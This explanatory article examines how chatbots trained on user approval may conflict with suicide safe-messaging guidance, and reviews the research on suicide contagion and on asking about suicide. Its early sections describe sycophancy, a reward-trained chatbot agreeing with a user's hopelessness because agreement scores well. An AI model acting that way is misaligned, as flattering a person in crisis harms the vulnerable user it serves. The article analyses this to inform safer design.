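# User approval and safe messaging guidelines in chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm

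## How user approval and suicide prevention guidance come into conflict

Some people who use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT write to them about wanting to die. Developers shape the chatbots' replies partly through ratings from users and paid workers. Suicide prevention organisations have long published advice on how to talk about suicide without adding to the danger. A reader in distress can call or text 988 in the United States, call Samaritans in the United Kingdom, or find a service elsewhere through the Find A Helpline directory.

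The reply a user rates higher may not be the one that suicide prevention guidance recommends. In a hypothetical example, a woman writes to a chatbot late at night that her marriage has ended, that she has been a burden on everyone for years, and that nothing is going to get better. One reply tells her that her conclusion makes sense after all she has been through. Another tells her that the end of a marriage can hurt this much, asks her plainly whether she is thinking about suicide, adds that despair can make the future look more settled than it is, and asks whom she could call tonight. If she were then asked to pick the better reply, she might well pick the first because it agrees with her and asks nothing of her. The second questions her conclusion when she feels surest of it and proposes a phone call that she may dread.

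Developers train chatbots partly on which replies people like. A person in suicidal crisis may like a reply that suicide prevention guidance warns against, and training on that preference can make the chatbot more likely to give similar replies to other people.

### How a chatbot learns from approval

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text. The program predicts the next word of a passage, and a training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text fluently. This stage does not make it helpful or careful, since the text includes forum quarrels and song lyrics as well as textbooks. Developers therefore usually train it further on good answers written out in full.

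Developers then train the model on human preferences. A person reads a user's message and two of the model's replies, then marks the better reply. Developers use large numbers of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which takes in a message and a reply and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like the reply. Training adjusts the reward model until it usually gives the reply people chose a higher number than the one they rejected.

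Once developers have a reward model, they no longer need a person to read every reply. The chatbot generates replies to a huge number of messages, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A rater may prefer a reply because it is correct, because it is kind, or because it takes the user's side in an argument, and the score does not show which. The reward model also scores conversations unlike any that raters have seen. If raters tended to favour agreement in conversations about essays and landlords, agreement may also score well in a conversation about suicide. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with or please the user even when this sacrifices accuracy or the user's interests.

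An approval signal is any sign that a user or rater liked a reply. Developers can draw on several, and they come from different people:

- Paid raters compare or score replies as a job. Many are lay raters, people without clinical training, and they judge a stranger's conversation from outside it. Some are specialists. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, some of whom wrote ideal replies or rated the safety of the model's own. Even these clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time.
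- Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks come from users who take the trouble to click, and nobody knows how well they represent the users who don't.
- Choices between replies come from users to whom the company shows two answers side by side. Here the person in distress is the judge of what the chatbot has just told her.
- Retention, meaning whether people return and how long they stay, comes from every user, without anyone asking them a question.

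Companies also use approval to help decide whether a change has made the product worse. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation into a later one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a test of whether the summaries lowered the quality of everyday chats. The company found no meaningful user preference between replies with and without them, and offered this as reassurance. Approval and safety did not conflict in that test, but everyday chats are where a conflict is least likely.

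Retention is the most disputed signal. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its goal is not to hold people's attention and that it cares more about being helpful than about time spent or clicks. These stated aims leave open how much weight continued use has in practice. Families who have sued the company allege that it designed ChatGPT to keep people engaged.

### Suicidal ideation, self-harm and safe messaging

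Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from passing wishes to a formed plan. Clinicians call it passive when a person wishes to be dead without intending to act, and active when the person thinks about acting. Self-harm means deliberately injuring oneself. When the person does not intend to die, clinicians call it non-suicidal self-injury, and people often do it to relieve acute emotional pain.

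*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop of AI companies, clinicians and people with lived experience, treats self-injury and suicidality as distinct behaviours that frequently occur in the same people over time. It discusses the two together partly because AI systems cannot easily work out what a person intends. It also stresses that people can move towards crisis and back towards stability, sometimes within one conversation. A reply therefore has some chance of helping as well as of doing harm. One sign of risk that clinicians listen for is the feeling of being a burden on others. The woman in the example expressed this feeling, and the first reply did not challenge it.

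Safe messaging guidelines are published advice on how to speak or write about suicide without raising risk. Health agencies and prevention charities first wrote them for the media, because studies had linked some reporting of suicides to later rises in suicide, an effect known as suicide contagion. Writers who follow the guidelines leave out methods, avoid presenting a death as the result of one cause or as a solution to someone's problems, and say where help is available. Crisis services have their own practices for conversation, such as QPR ("question, persuade, refer"), which Saltz and Leibowicz describe. QPR trains members of the public to ask someone directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help, and put them in touch with it. The second reply to the woman roughly follows these steps.

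### How many people this concerns

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study of people who had turned to chatbots in a mental health crisis, cites the first rate alongside an estimate of 800 million weekly users. Together, these figures imply about 1.2 million people a week.

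OpenAI called the 0.15% estimate an initial analysis and warned that small differences in measurement can change it considerably because the conversations are so rare. It compared the problem to screening for an uncommon disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detection system that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would add 400,000 people a week to the raw count. The estimate could also be too low. It covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it may miss users who hint, or who write of wishing to be dead without mentioning a plan or intent.

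ChatGPT has grown considerably since then, but OpenAI has not updated the published rate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new estimate of how many show signs of suicidal intent. Neither did the May update on safety summaries. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) cites Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, as saying that weekly users had reached 1.2 billion by November. If the old rate still held, about 1.8 million people would now show such signs each week. This is an extrapolation, and the actual number may differ because both the users and the model have changed.

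Neither total is a forecast of deaths. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Suicidal thoughts are also not limited to people who use chatbots. Ajmani and colleagues cite a figure of 12.8 million American adults who seriously considered suicide in 2023.

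Surveys cover a wider group, people who use chatbots for mental health support of any kind, most of whom are presumably not in crisis. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, found that one in ten use chatbots for emotional support. The share was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). A poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026), taken at almost the same time, found that 16% of adults, and 28% of those under 30, had used chatbots for information or advice on mental health in the past year. This question was broader than Pew's and included people who only looked up a symptom. When KFF asked about talking through personal concerns as one would with a companion, the share fell to 9%, close to Pew's figure.

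People with more need or fewer alternatives are more likely to use AI for mental health support. In the KFF poll, 30% of uninsured adults had turned to AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study limited to adults who already use generative AI. Nearly a third of them had used it to seek help with their mental health, including almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

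The practice is growing quickly among young people. *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a national survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 that RAND carried out in November 2025. In the survey, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About as many, 19.8%, had received counselling from a professional. Of those who used chatbots this way, 63% had told nobody, so in most cases no parent or clinician was in a position to notice a bad reply.

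In RAND's survey, 92% of these users called the advice somewhat or very helpful. In KFF's, 85% were at least somewhat satisfied with the replies on mental health, though only 27% were very satisfied. The RAND researchers caution that their figure may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter rather than the quality of the guidance. A thumbs-up has the same weakness, because users can give one to a flattering reply as well as a sound one.

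### Method details and agreement with hopelessness

Guidance opposes two things that a person in crisis may want from a chatbot, and they call for different remedies.

One conflict concerns information about methods of suicide and self-harm. A developer can write a rule against giving this information and enforce it even if users dislike it. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions, and that it also uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to block replies that break the rule. A user may resent a refusal and click thumbs-down, but the developer can discount that rating because a reviewer can usually tell from the reply alone whether it contains the forbidden detail. Enforcement still fails at times. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and that parts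 of the model's safety training could degrade in long conversations. A question may also look ordinary without the context of the user's earlier messages. The safety summaries of 2026 are meant to address this problem.

User approval and prevention guidance also conflict when a chatbot agrees with a user's hopelessness. A reply that agrees nothing will improve, or treats suicide as reasonable, may contain no facts that a filter could catch. It also closely resembles validation, which good crisis support requires. Validation means acknowledging that a person's feelings are real and understandable, while endorsement means agreeing with their interpretation or conclusion. "It makes sense that you feel this way" is validation, but changing a few words can turn it into endorsement. Someone who longs to be understood may welcome either, and a lay rater told to reward empathy may score them the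 same. Approval is therefore much less useful here for telling safe replies from unsafe ones, and a list of banned content is hardly useful at all.

Developers can still write a rule about it, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it amended its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The amended version says a model should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental or emotional distress. Applying such a rule to despair takes judgement, because much of what a person in crisis says may be true. The woman's marriage has ended, and a reply that disputed this or moved on too quickly would fail her too. But her belief that nothing will get better is a prediction, and a reply can take her pain seriously without agreeing with that prediction.

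## Suicide contagion research and the guidelines built on it

Most of the evidence behind safe messaging guidelines comes from comparing counts of deaths before and after news stories. A smaller body of work covers television and music. Researchers cannot randomly assign countries to see a front-page story, so much of the debate is about what else might have changed the counts at the same time.

### Newspaper coverage and later suicides

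David Phillips, an American sociologist, began modern research on suicide contagion in 1974. He compared the number of suicides after a front-page story about a suicide with the number in the same month of neighbouring years. *When severe violence becomes a script* (2026), a paper on media and imitation, summarises his finding that suicide rates increased after such coverage. Phillips called this the Werther effect, after Goethe's 1774 novel, whose hero dies by suicide. People at the time linked the book to deaths among young men, though the evidence is anecdotal.

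Austria provided an early test of whether changing news coverage could reduce suicides. In Vienna, suicides of one type rose significantly between 1984 and mid-1987, while newspapers reported them sensationally. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines and asked editors to cut back the stories or drop them. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide*, a scoping review, reports that suicides and attempts of this type fell from 19 in the first half of 1987 to 3 in the second, and also reports a 75% decrease that lasted for five years.

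These are small numbers from one city, with no comparison group. Campaigns also tend to begin when the problem is at its worst, and an unusually bad period often subsides without help. *The socio-environmental determinants*, another systematic review, indicates that access to the method had widened during the years of heavy coverage. This might explain part of the earlier rise, but not a sudden fall. However, one of the original evaluations found no significant association between clusters of these suicides and press reports.

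A later analysis of suicides across Austria provided better support. Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026) note in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* that the decrease was clearest in regions where newspapers worked closely with the guidelines' developers, a pattern that a nationwide trend would not easily produce.

By 2020 there were enough studies to pool. For *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020), Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues searched 8,823 references and kept 31 studies that compared suicides before and after non-fictional media reports, with a follow-up of two months or less. They based their main results on the 20 studies with only a moderate risk of bias.

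Suicides in the general population rose by 13% after the media reported a celebrity's death by suicide, according to an estimate that combined 14 studies with a median follow-up of 28 days. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 8 to 18%.

When reports named the method, suicides by that method rose by 30% (18 to 44%, 11 studies). This figure does not come from comparing reports that named the method with reports that left it out, so editors cannot use it to estimate how many deaths omitting the method would prevent. A 30% rise in suicides by one method can accompany a 13% rise overall because each method accounts for only a fraction of all suicides.

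The researchers found no clear association between general suicide reporting and suicides. Each additional article was associated with a 0.2% rise, and the confidence interval included zero. Only five studies contributed, and most tracked suicides for a few days at most. Their search terms included every article that mentioned suicide, so the effects of harmful and helpful articles could have cancelled each other out. Later authors sometimes overlook the distinction between celebrity deaths and other news. For example, *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* cites the 13% figure as the effect of "extensive reporting", although it applies to reporting on celebrity suicides.

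Results behind the celebrity estimate varied widely between studies, and three of the 14 studies concerned the same actor. When the researchers kept only one of those three, the estimate fell to 10%. They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of studies that find no effect to stay unpublished, which would make the true figure smaller still. Using the same test, they found no such signs for the estimate on methods.

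In South Korea the reaction appears to be faster and larger. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) analysed daily deaths from 2005 to 2018 and found that suicides rose by an average of 16.4% within a day of reports of a celebrity's suicide. Women and younger people reacted more strongly, and people reacted more to the death of a celebrity of their own sex.

### Stories of coping

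In 2010, a team in Vienna led by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler tested whether accounts of people who came through a suicidal crisis might protect readers, as other accounts of suicide can harm them. The team sorted Austrian press reports by content and compared suicides before and after each kind. Suicides decreased after reports about people who had considered suicide but coped with the crisis, and increased after reports that described a method. The team named the protective pattern the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is preparing to end his life when others persuade him not to.

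The study was observational, like most of those on harm, and editors may run hopeful stories at times that differ in other ways. Researchers have since been able to run experiments, because it is ethical to randomly assign people to read a story of recovery. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, a report of one such trial, describes a handful of earlier trials in the general population or online samples, which suggested a benefit. The main outcome in those earlier trials was suicidal ideation, and a person may report fewer suicidal thoughts after reading an article without being any less likely to die by suicide months later.

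A hip hop song allowed researchers to study deaths themselves. In April 2017 the American rapper Logic released a track whose title was the phone number of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, which people in the United States now reach on 988. In the song, a caller tells a counsellor that he no longer wants to live. In the video, the young man's life improves after the call.

In *Association of Logic's hip hop song "1-800-273-8255" with Lifeline calls and suicides*, Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021) used Twitter posts to identify 34 days when the public was paying attention to the song, after its release and two televised award ceremonies. They fitted a model to daily figures from 2010 onwards to predict calls and suicides without the song, allowing for several celebrity deaths in the same period. Over those 34 days, the Lifeline received 9,915 more calls than predicted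 (6.9%), and there were 245 fewer suicides than predicted (5.5%, with an interval from 0.8 to 10.1%).

The increase in calls is well supported, but the decrease in suicides is much less certain. None of the three events showed a significant fall in suicides by itself, and when the researchers added two smaller bursts of attention, the decrease was no longer significant, while the increase in calls remained. An increase in calls also doesn't prove that a message was safe, since calls to the Lifeline also go up after celebrity suicides, when deaths tend to rise. Logic's song was unusual because calls increased without an increase in suicides.

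The modelling study *Is the narrative the message?* also found that suicides declined over time after reports with a protective narrative, increased after reports with a harmful one, and changed little after reports with neither.

### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

On 31 March 2017, four weeks before Logic's song came out, Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama series about a teenage girl who dies by suicide. Prevention specialists objected that it showed the suicide graphically and offered simple explanations for it. Netflix added warnings and eventually removed the scene of her death.

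*Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) examined monthly American suicide rates from 2013 to 2017. Among people aged 10 to 17, the rate in April 2017 was 28.9% higher than the earlier trend and the time of year would predict. The researchers estimated 195 more suicides than forecast in this age group between April and December. They found no significant change in suicides among adults or in homicides, which they used to check for wider social disturbances.

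The researchers had expected girls to be most affected, because the main character is a girl, but only boys showed a significant increase. The rate was also above the forecast in March, even though Netflix showed only trailers until it released the series on the last day of the month.

Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*. They studied a slightly older group and reported increases among both sexes, with signs of a larger increase among girls. MedUni Vienna's *"13 Reasons Why": Increase in suicides in USA following TV series* (2019) puts the overall increase at 13%, or about 94 deaths, among people aged 10 to 19 over three months.

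Daniel Romer, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, suspected that both teams had mistaken a longer trend for an effect of the series. Suicide among young Americans had been rising since 2008, and the rate for young men aged 15 to 19 rose by 20% between 2016 and 2017. In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, Romer (2020) removed the long-term trend from the monthly figures, then removed autocorrelation, the tendency of one month's figure to resemble those just before it. The April increase among boys remained but was no larger than the one in March. He found no significant increase over the three months after the release. Girls showed a small increase in April alone, which could have been chance.

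Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that Romer had reproduced their main finding, the April rise in suicides among boys. They said their own models already accounted for trend and season, while his ignored season. They also argued that the trailers could explain the rise in March, and that boys could identify with a male character who attempts suicide in the series.

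Romer's reply was more convincing on the trend than on seasonal effects. In *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020), he argued that the forecasting model assumed a straight-line trend when the real one curved upwards, so it underestimated expected deaths throughout 2017. This matters for the figure of 195 because 137 of those deaths fell between May and December. He also cited a study of Google data that found no noticeable rise in suicide-related searches until about a week after the release, which made it hard to believe that trailers had caused contagion in March.

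Both sides had used monthly totals, which are too coarse to separate the end of March from the beginning of April. Romer later obtained weekly data for 2013 to 2018. *Seasonal changes in adolescent suicide explain controversial 13 Reasons Why findings*, an account of the work by his institute, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, describes a pattern that follows the school year, rising in spring and falling in the summer holidays. When he adjusted for this pattern, the apparent effect disappeared. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2024) contested the analysis in a letter to the journal, and Romer defended it in a *Letter to the Editor*.

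The series may have harmed some viewers and helped others. Romer and colleagues surveyed young adults before and after the second season. Those who stopped partway through showed higher risk afterwards, while those who watched to the end showed lower risk. Viewers chose whether to stop, however, and the most distressed may have been the most likely to do so. Still, if both effects are real, a national total would show only the difference between them. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a 2023 review of 27 papers on the series, reported both benefits and harms but concluded that the methods were too limited to establish cause.

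The increase in the spring of 2017 did happen, but national data cannot show how much of it, if any, was due to the series. This especially weakens the case for contagion from fiction. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* found only two studies of deaths after fictional portrayals with no more than a moderate risk of bias, and both were about *13 Reasons Why*. Romer's objection applies less to the research on celebrities, because celebrity deaths have occurred at many times of year and in many countries, whereas a single release date can easily coincide with a seasonal peak.

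### Proposed mechanisms

Researchers usually describe contagion as a form of imitation and give three explanations of what makes it more likely. People may identify with the person who died. Coverage may make suicide seem a normal or acceptable way to deal with difficulty. Coverage may also bring a particular method to mind for someone already vulnerable.

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues used their 2020 results to assess these accounts. They reasoned that if coverage only taught people about methods, some people who would have died anyway might use a different method, and the total number of suicides would not necessarily change. The total did rise, so knowledge of methods is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Deaths by the reported method rose more steeply, which suggests that this knowledge is part of the explanation. Suicides increased by 17% after the deaths of entertainers and by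 8% after those of other celebrities, such as politicians, which supports identification. The stronger reactions in South Korea to celebrities of the same sex also support it.

These observations do not clearly distinguish between the accounts. Someone who identifies closely with a performer may copy the performer's method for that reason, so the figure on methods could partly reflect identification. Entertainers also receive more coverage than regional politicians, so the difference between 17% and 8% may come from greater exposure. The boys in the *13 Reasons Why* data fit the identification account badly unless one accepts the argument about a minor character.

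Normalisation has the least support from counts of deaths, because death records don't show what the person believed. Experiments that measure thoughts and feelings come closer to testing it. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite several in which media portrayals of suicide worsened mood, self-esteem or suicidal thoughts, especially among people who had considered suicide before. But a change in mood could come from identification as easily as from a belief that suicide is acceptable.

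### What current guidelines ask

The World Health Organization (WHO) first issued guidance for media professionals in 2000. It has revised the document three times with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, most recently in 2023. The first edition was mainly about avoiding harm, while later ones also encourage stories of coping and recovery. The 2023 edition has 14 recommendations, six on what to do and eight on what to avoid.

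Other organisations adapt the same advice for their own audiences. The charity Samaritans advises British and Irish newsrooms, and reportingonsuicide.org advises American journalists. The National Action Alliance for Suicide Prevention, a US public-private partnership, also advises people who write public campaigns or make films and television. Samaritans and reportingonsuicide.org ask writers to say that someone "died by suicide" and to avoid "committed", which suggests a crime. That rule is based on concern about stigma, and no study of deaths supports it. All of this guidance is for people addressing an audience, so applying it to a private conversation needs further justification.

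Some of the WHO's recommendations have stronger support than others. In the table, direct evidence means that studies link the feature itself to later suicides. Indirect evidence concerns a related outcome, such as suicidal thoughts or calls for help. Expert consensus means that a rule rests mainly on professional judgement and a plausible mechanism.

| Recommendation | Support | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
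| Do not describe the method | Direct | More suicides by the same method after celebrity reports that name it |
| Take particular care with celebrity suicides | Direct | 13% rise in the pooled studies |
| Do not name or describe the place | Direct, but thin | A few studies of particular places and events |
| Do not give stories prominence or repeat them unduly | Direct, but mixed | Higher suicide rates with heavy coverage in Austria; no clear effect per article in the pooled studies |
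| Report stories of coping | Direct, but fragile; also indirect | The 2010 study and Logic's song; trials that measured suicidal thoughts |
| Say where to find help | Indirect | More calls to the Lifeline, though the number came inside a story of recovery |
| Give accurate facts about suicide and prevention | Mostly indirect | Research on stigma and help-seeking; one study linking myths in the press to later suicides |
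| Do not sensationalise, romanticise or normalise suicide, or present it as a solution | Direct for one element only | More suicides after reports that portray suicide as inevitable |
| Do not reduce a death to a single cause | Expert consensus | Concern about public misconceptions |
| Avoid sensational headlines, images, recordings and the contents of notes | Expert consensus | Likely to increase prominence and identification |
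| Take care when interviewing bereaved people and those with lived experience; recognise the effect on journalists | Expert consensus | Protects the people involved |

The Austrian evidence on heavy coverage comes from *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism* (Mestas and Arendt, 2024), which analysed 14,638 articles. For chatbots, the most important difference between the rows is that the rule against describing methods has some of the best evidence in the field, while the rule against presenting suicide as a solution relies more on judgement. The second rule is the closest to a ban on endorsing hopelessness.

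### The critics' case and the reply

Journalists in several countries have resisted the guidelines, arguing that the evidence does not justify changing how they report. Their best argument is confounding, the possibility that something else explains both the coverage and the deaths. A recession, for example, might both increase suicides and lead newspapers to write about them. Researchers can adjust for influences such as unemployment, season and trend, but only for those they have thought of and measured. In the dispute over *13 Reasons Why*, experienced statisticians adjusted the same figures in different ways and disagreed about whether there was an effect.

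Reviewers also differ on how consistent the literature is. An earlier analysis by the sociologist Steven Stack covered 55 studies of non-fictional reports and found an apparent Werther effect in only 36% of them. Sisask and Värnik (2012), in *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention*, found only four studies with no significant association, all from before 1990, but warned that this number might be low because researchers may not publish null results. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, including Stack, objected that his earlier analysis ignored study quality and recorded only whether suicides had increased, not by how much.

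There is less evidence for individual rules than for contagion as a whole. A sensational article is likely to break several rules at once, for example by describing the method in detail under a dramatic front-page headline. If suicides rise afterwards, nobody can tell which feature mattered. None of the studies in the 2020 meta-analysis classified reports by how well they followed the guidelines, though that comparison would help most.

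Evidence that the guidelines themselves save lives is even weaker. Scotti Requena and colleagues pooled 15 studies from 11 countries that compared reporting before and after a guideline was introduced. The share of stories that left out the method rose by 33%, the share that avoided blaming a single cause rose by 16%, and the share that gave accurate information about suicide and its prevention rose by 56%. The researchers found no clear improvement on the other recommendations, and newspapers may have become slightly more likely to report the contents of suicide notes.

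Only three of the 15 studies counted suicides. Their combined estimate was that suicides were 3% lower after the guidelines, with an interval from 16% lower to 11% higher. That range is compatible with a worthwhile benefit, no benefit, or a small increase in suicides. The results varied sharply, with a large reduction in Austria but not in Canada. Scotti Requena and colleagues, who wrote several of the studies they reviewed, suggest that guidelines work when journalists help to develop them and receive training. They could not test this because too few studies recorded how much training had taken place.

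Defenders of the guidelines have a good answer to the objection that the findings are confounded. A recession or a hard winter might raise the total number of suicides, but there is no obvious reason it would raise deaths by the one method that newspapers have just described. Effects were also larger after the deaths of entertainers, and in Austria the benefit was larger where the press cooperated more. Both findings fit contagion better than a general rise in distress. This evidence is not experimental, but a rival explanation would have to account for all of it.

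The objection that there is little evidence for single rules is harder to answer. Scotti Requena and colleagues point out that a guideline succeeds by preventing an increase, which is difficult to measure. They also argue that the guidelines are unlikely to do harm. This is a reasonable basis for a newspaper to keep a rule whose separate effect nobody has measured, because a story loses little when it omits a detail, but a person asking for help may lose more when the reply leaves something out.

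## Which safe messaging rules carry over to a private conversation

A chatbot may be answering one person who has just said they are thinking about suicide, whereas a newspaper editor writes for thousands of strangers, most of whom are not. If the chatbot avoids the subject, the person may conclude that they should not have raised it.

Each chatbot reply has a single reader, but the same model answers everyone who sends a similar message, so a developer who changes the model's behaviour is deciding for a mass audience.

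### Guidelines for young people talking online

The *#chatsafe* guidelines from Orygen, a youth mental health institute in Melbourne, come closest to connecting public messaging with private conversation. The second edition (Thorn, McKay and colleagues, 2023) is for people aged 12 to 25 and covers public posts about suicide and self-harm as well as messages to someone who may be in danger.

The advice on public posts closely follows the media guidelines. For direct replies, Thorn and colleagues suggest acknowledging the person's feelings, explaining exactly what caused concern, and letting the person describe the experience in their own words. The helper can then encourage the person to call a helpline or see a professional. Some rules are less strict in private. For example, the guide advises against joking about suicide but says humour may help between close friends talking one to one.

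To choose the advice in *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online*, Robinson, Thorn and colleagues (2023) drew up 427 statements from published research, existing guidance and discussions. They put these to a panel of 29 professionals and another of 74 young people, and at least 80% of each panel had to approve a statement for it to pass. After two rounds and some additions, 191 had passed. Agreement among informed people cannot show that the advice prevents harm.

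In their guide, Thorn and colleagues tell young people that they may end a conversation at any time, especially if the other person becomes more distressed. The helper might be a frightened 15-year-old who also needs protection. A developer can't use that reason to justify a chatbot that stops responding when the user is in greater danger.

The 2018 edition advised asking directly whether someone was suicidal, which crisis services consider basic, but neither panel approved that item for the new edition. Robinson and colleagues suggest that some items may have failed because they don't suit most situations. They still included an explanation that asking is not dangerous. Orygen's other materials are more encouraging. *#chatsafe Top 10 tips* tells readers that it is fine to ask, and in *What young people want their parents and carers to know*, young people request that their families ask them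 directly.

### Asking about suicide

Media guidelines discourage prominent or repeated coverage of suicide. A developer who applied this literally to conversation would make the chatbot avoid the subject. Some doctors have also been reluctant to raise it. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, cite a survey of 170 German primary-care doctors in which 23% said they would not assess suicide risk in depressed elderly patients because they worried about encouraging suicidal thoughts.

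Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 papers published between 2001 and 2013, and none found a statistically significant increase in suicidal ideation after people answered questions about it. In one trial, researchers asked 1,172 high-school students about suicide and asked 1,170 others no sensitive questions. Two days later, the first group was less distressed than the second.

Several of the 13 papers studied telephone counselling or follow-up calls after a suicide attempt rather than the question by itself, so the support could have outweighed any harm from asking. Later reviewers chose their studies more narrowly. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (DeCou and Schumann, 2018) pooled research designed to detect harm from the assessment itself and found no significant harmful effect. *What's the harm in asking*, a meta-analysis of eight studies that compared people who were and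 were not asked, found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress.

The largest of these analyses, by Blades and colleagues, combined data on 13,192 people. As The Mental Elf's *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help* explains, participants in four samples were less likely to report a later suicide attempt if the research had exposed them to suicide-related content. But ethics committees had approved every study, so participants probably had safeguards that a chatbot user lacks. The analysis also did not establish what happens when people discuss methods. It supports asking whether someone is thinking about suicide, but not every conversation on the subject.

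Repeated questions may bother some people. Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, questioned 82 people with current suicidal ideation four times a day for three weeks. The questions had no apparent effect on their mood ratings during that time, but 18% later said that taking part had affected their suicidal thoughts. People with more severe symptoms were more likely to report bad effects. A chatbot that repeats the same question after every message could therefore distress users with more severe symptoms, who most need its help.

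The wording of the question matters as well. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* reports that psychiatrists tended to invite patients to confirm that they were not suicidal, which made patients more likely to deny it. When a patient said no, the psychiatrist moved on. That is risky because most people who die by suicide deny having suicidal thoughts, according to AusDoc's *Landmark study shakes long-held view on risks of suicide ideation*. A chatbot should ask plainly whether someone is suicidal and keep paying attention if the answer is no.

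### What helpers do in better crisis calls

Crisis lines provide evidence on what to do after asking someone about suicide. Mishara and Daigle's *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers* covers 617 calls to two Canadian centres. Researchers listened to the calls and sorted the volunteers' responses into 20 categories. Callers became less depressed in 14% of calls and less urgently suicidal in 27%. In 68%, the caller and volunteer agreed on a "contract", which callers kept in just over half of the cases with follow-up data.

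The volunteers were fairly directive overall. Within that approach, Mishara and Daigle found that callers' mood improved more when a larger share of the volunteers' responses were non-directive. In this style, associated with the psychologist Carl Rogers, the helper reflects the caller's feelings without steering the conversation. The result supports combining warmth with some direction.

A later American project monitored 2,611 calls to 14 centres. *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007) reports that the quality of help varied greatly between centres. A companion analysis of 1,431 crisis calls linked better outcomes to empathy, respect and collaborative problem-solving, but found no significant link between active listening and outcomes.

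Callers in these studies were not randomly assigned to a style of help, and a caller who is already calming down may be easier to work with. Most outcomes were also measured only during the call. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) followed callers for longer. Suicidality fell among 1,085 callers during their calls and kept falling in the following weeks among those who took part in the follow-up, but only 35% did, and those who were doing badly may have been harder to reach.

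### Translating the media rules

The ban on method details applies fully in private conversation. The studies of news coverage support it, and a user in a private conversation may already be considering a particular method, which is another reason for the ban. Frances (2025), in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself. She says that reducing access to the method a person has in mind is one of the most effective forms of prevention.

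In counselling on access to means, a clinician helps a person make anything they might use to harm themselves harder to reach. This requires mentioning means, which an editor would leave out, so a filter that blocked every reference to them would also block this advice. A chatbot can offer the advice in general terms. In a February 2026 reply about self-injury that Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce, ChatGPT suggested moving anything harmful out of reach or going somewhere safer, without naming an object. The practical details are better left to a friend, relative or clinician who can help in person.

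The rule against naming a single cause changes more. Editors should not attribute a death to one event, but a person in crisis may blame one event for all her pain, and lecturing her on the complexity of suicide would sound like a rebuke. Thorn and colleagues advise listening without judgement or interruption. The chatbot should still not say that anyone in her situation would want to die. It can ask what else has been happening, which may reveal other problems that someone could help with.

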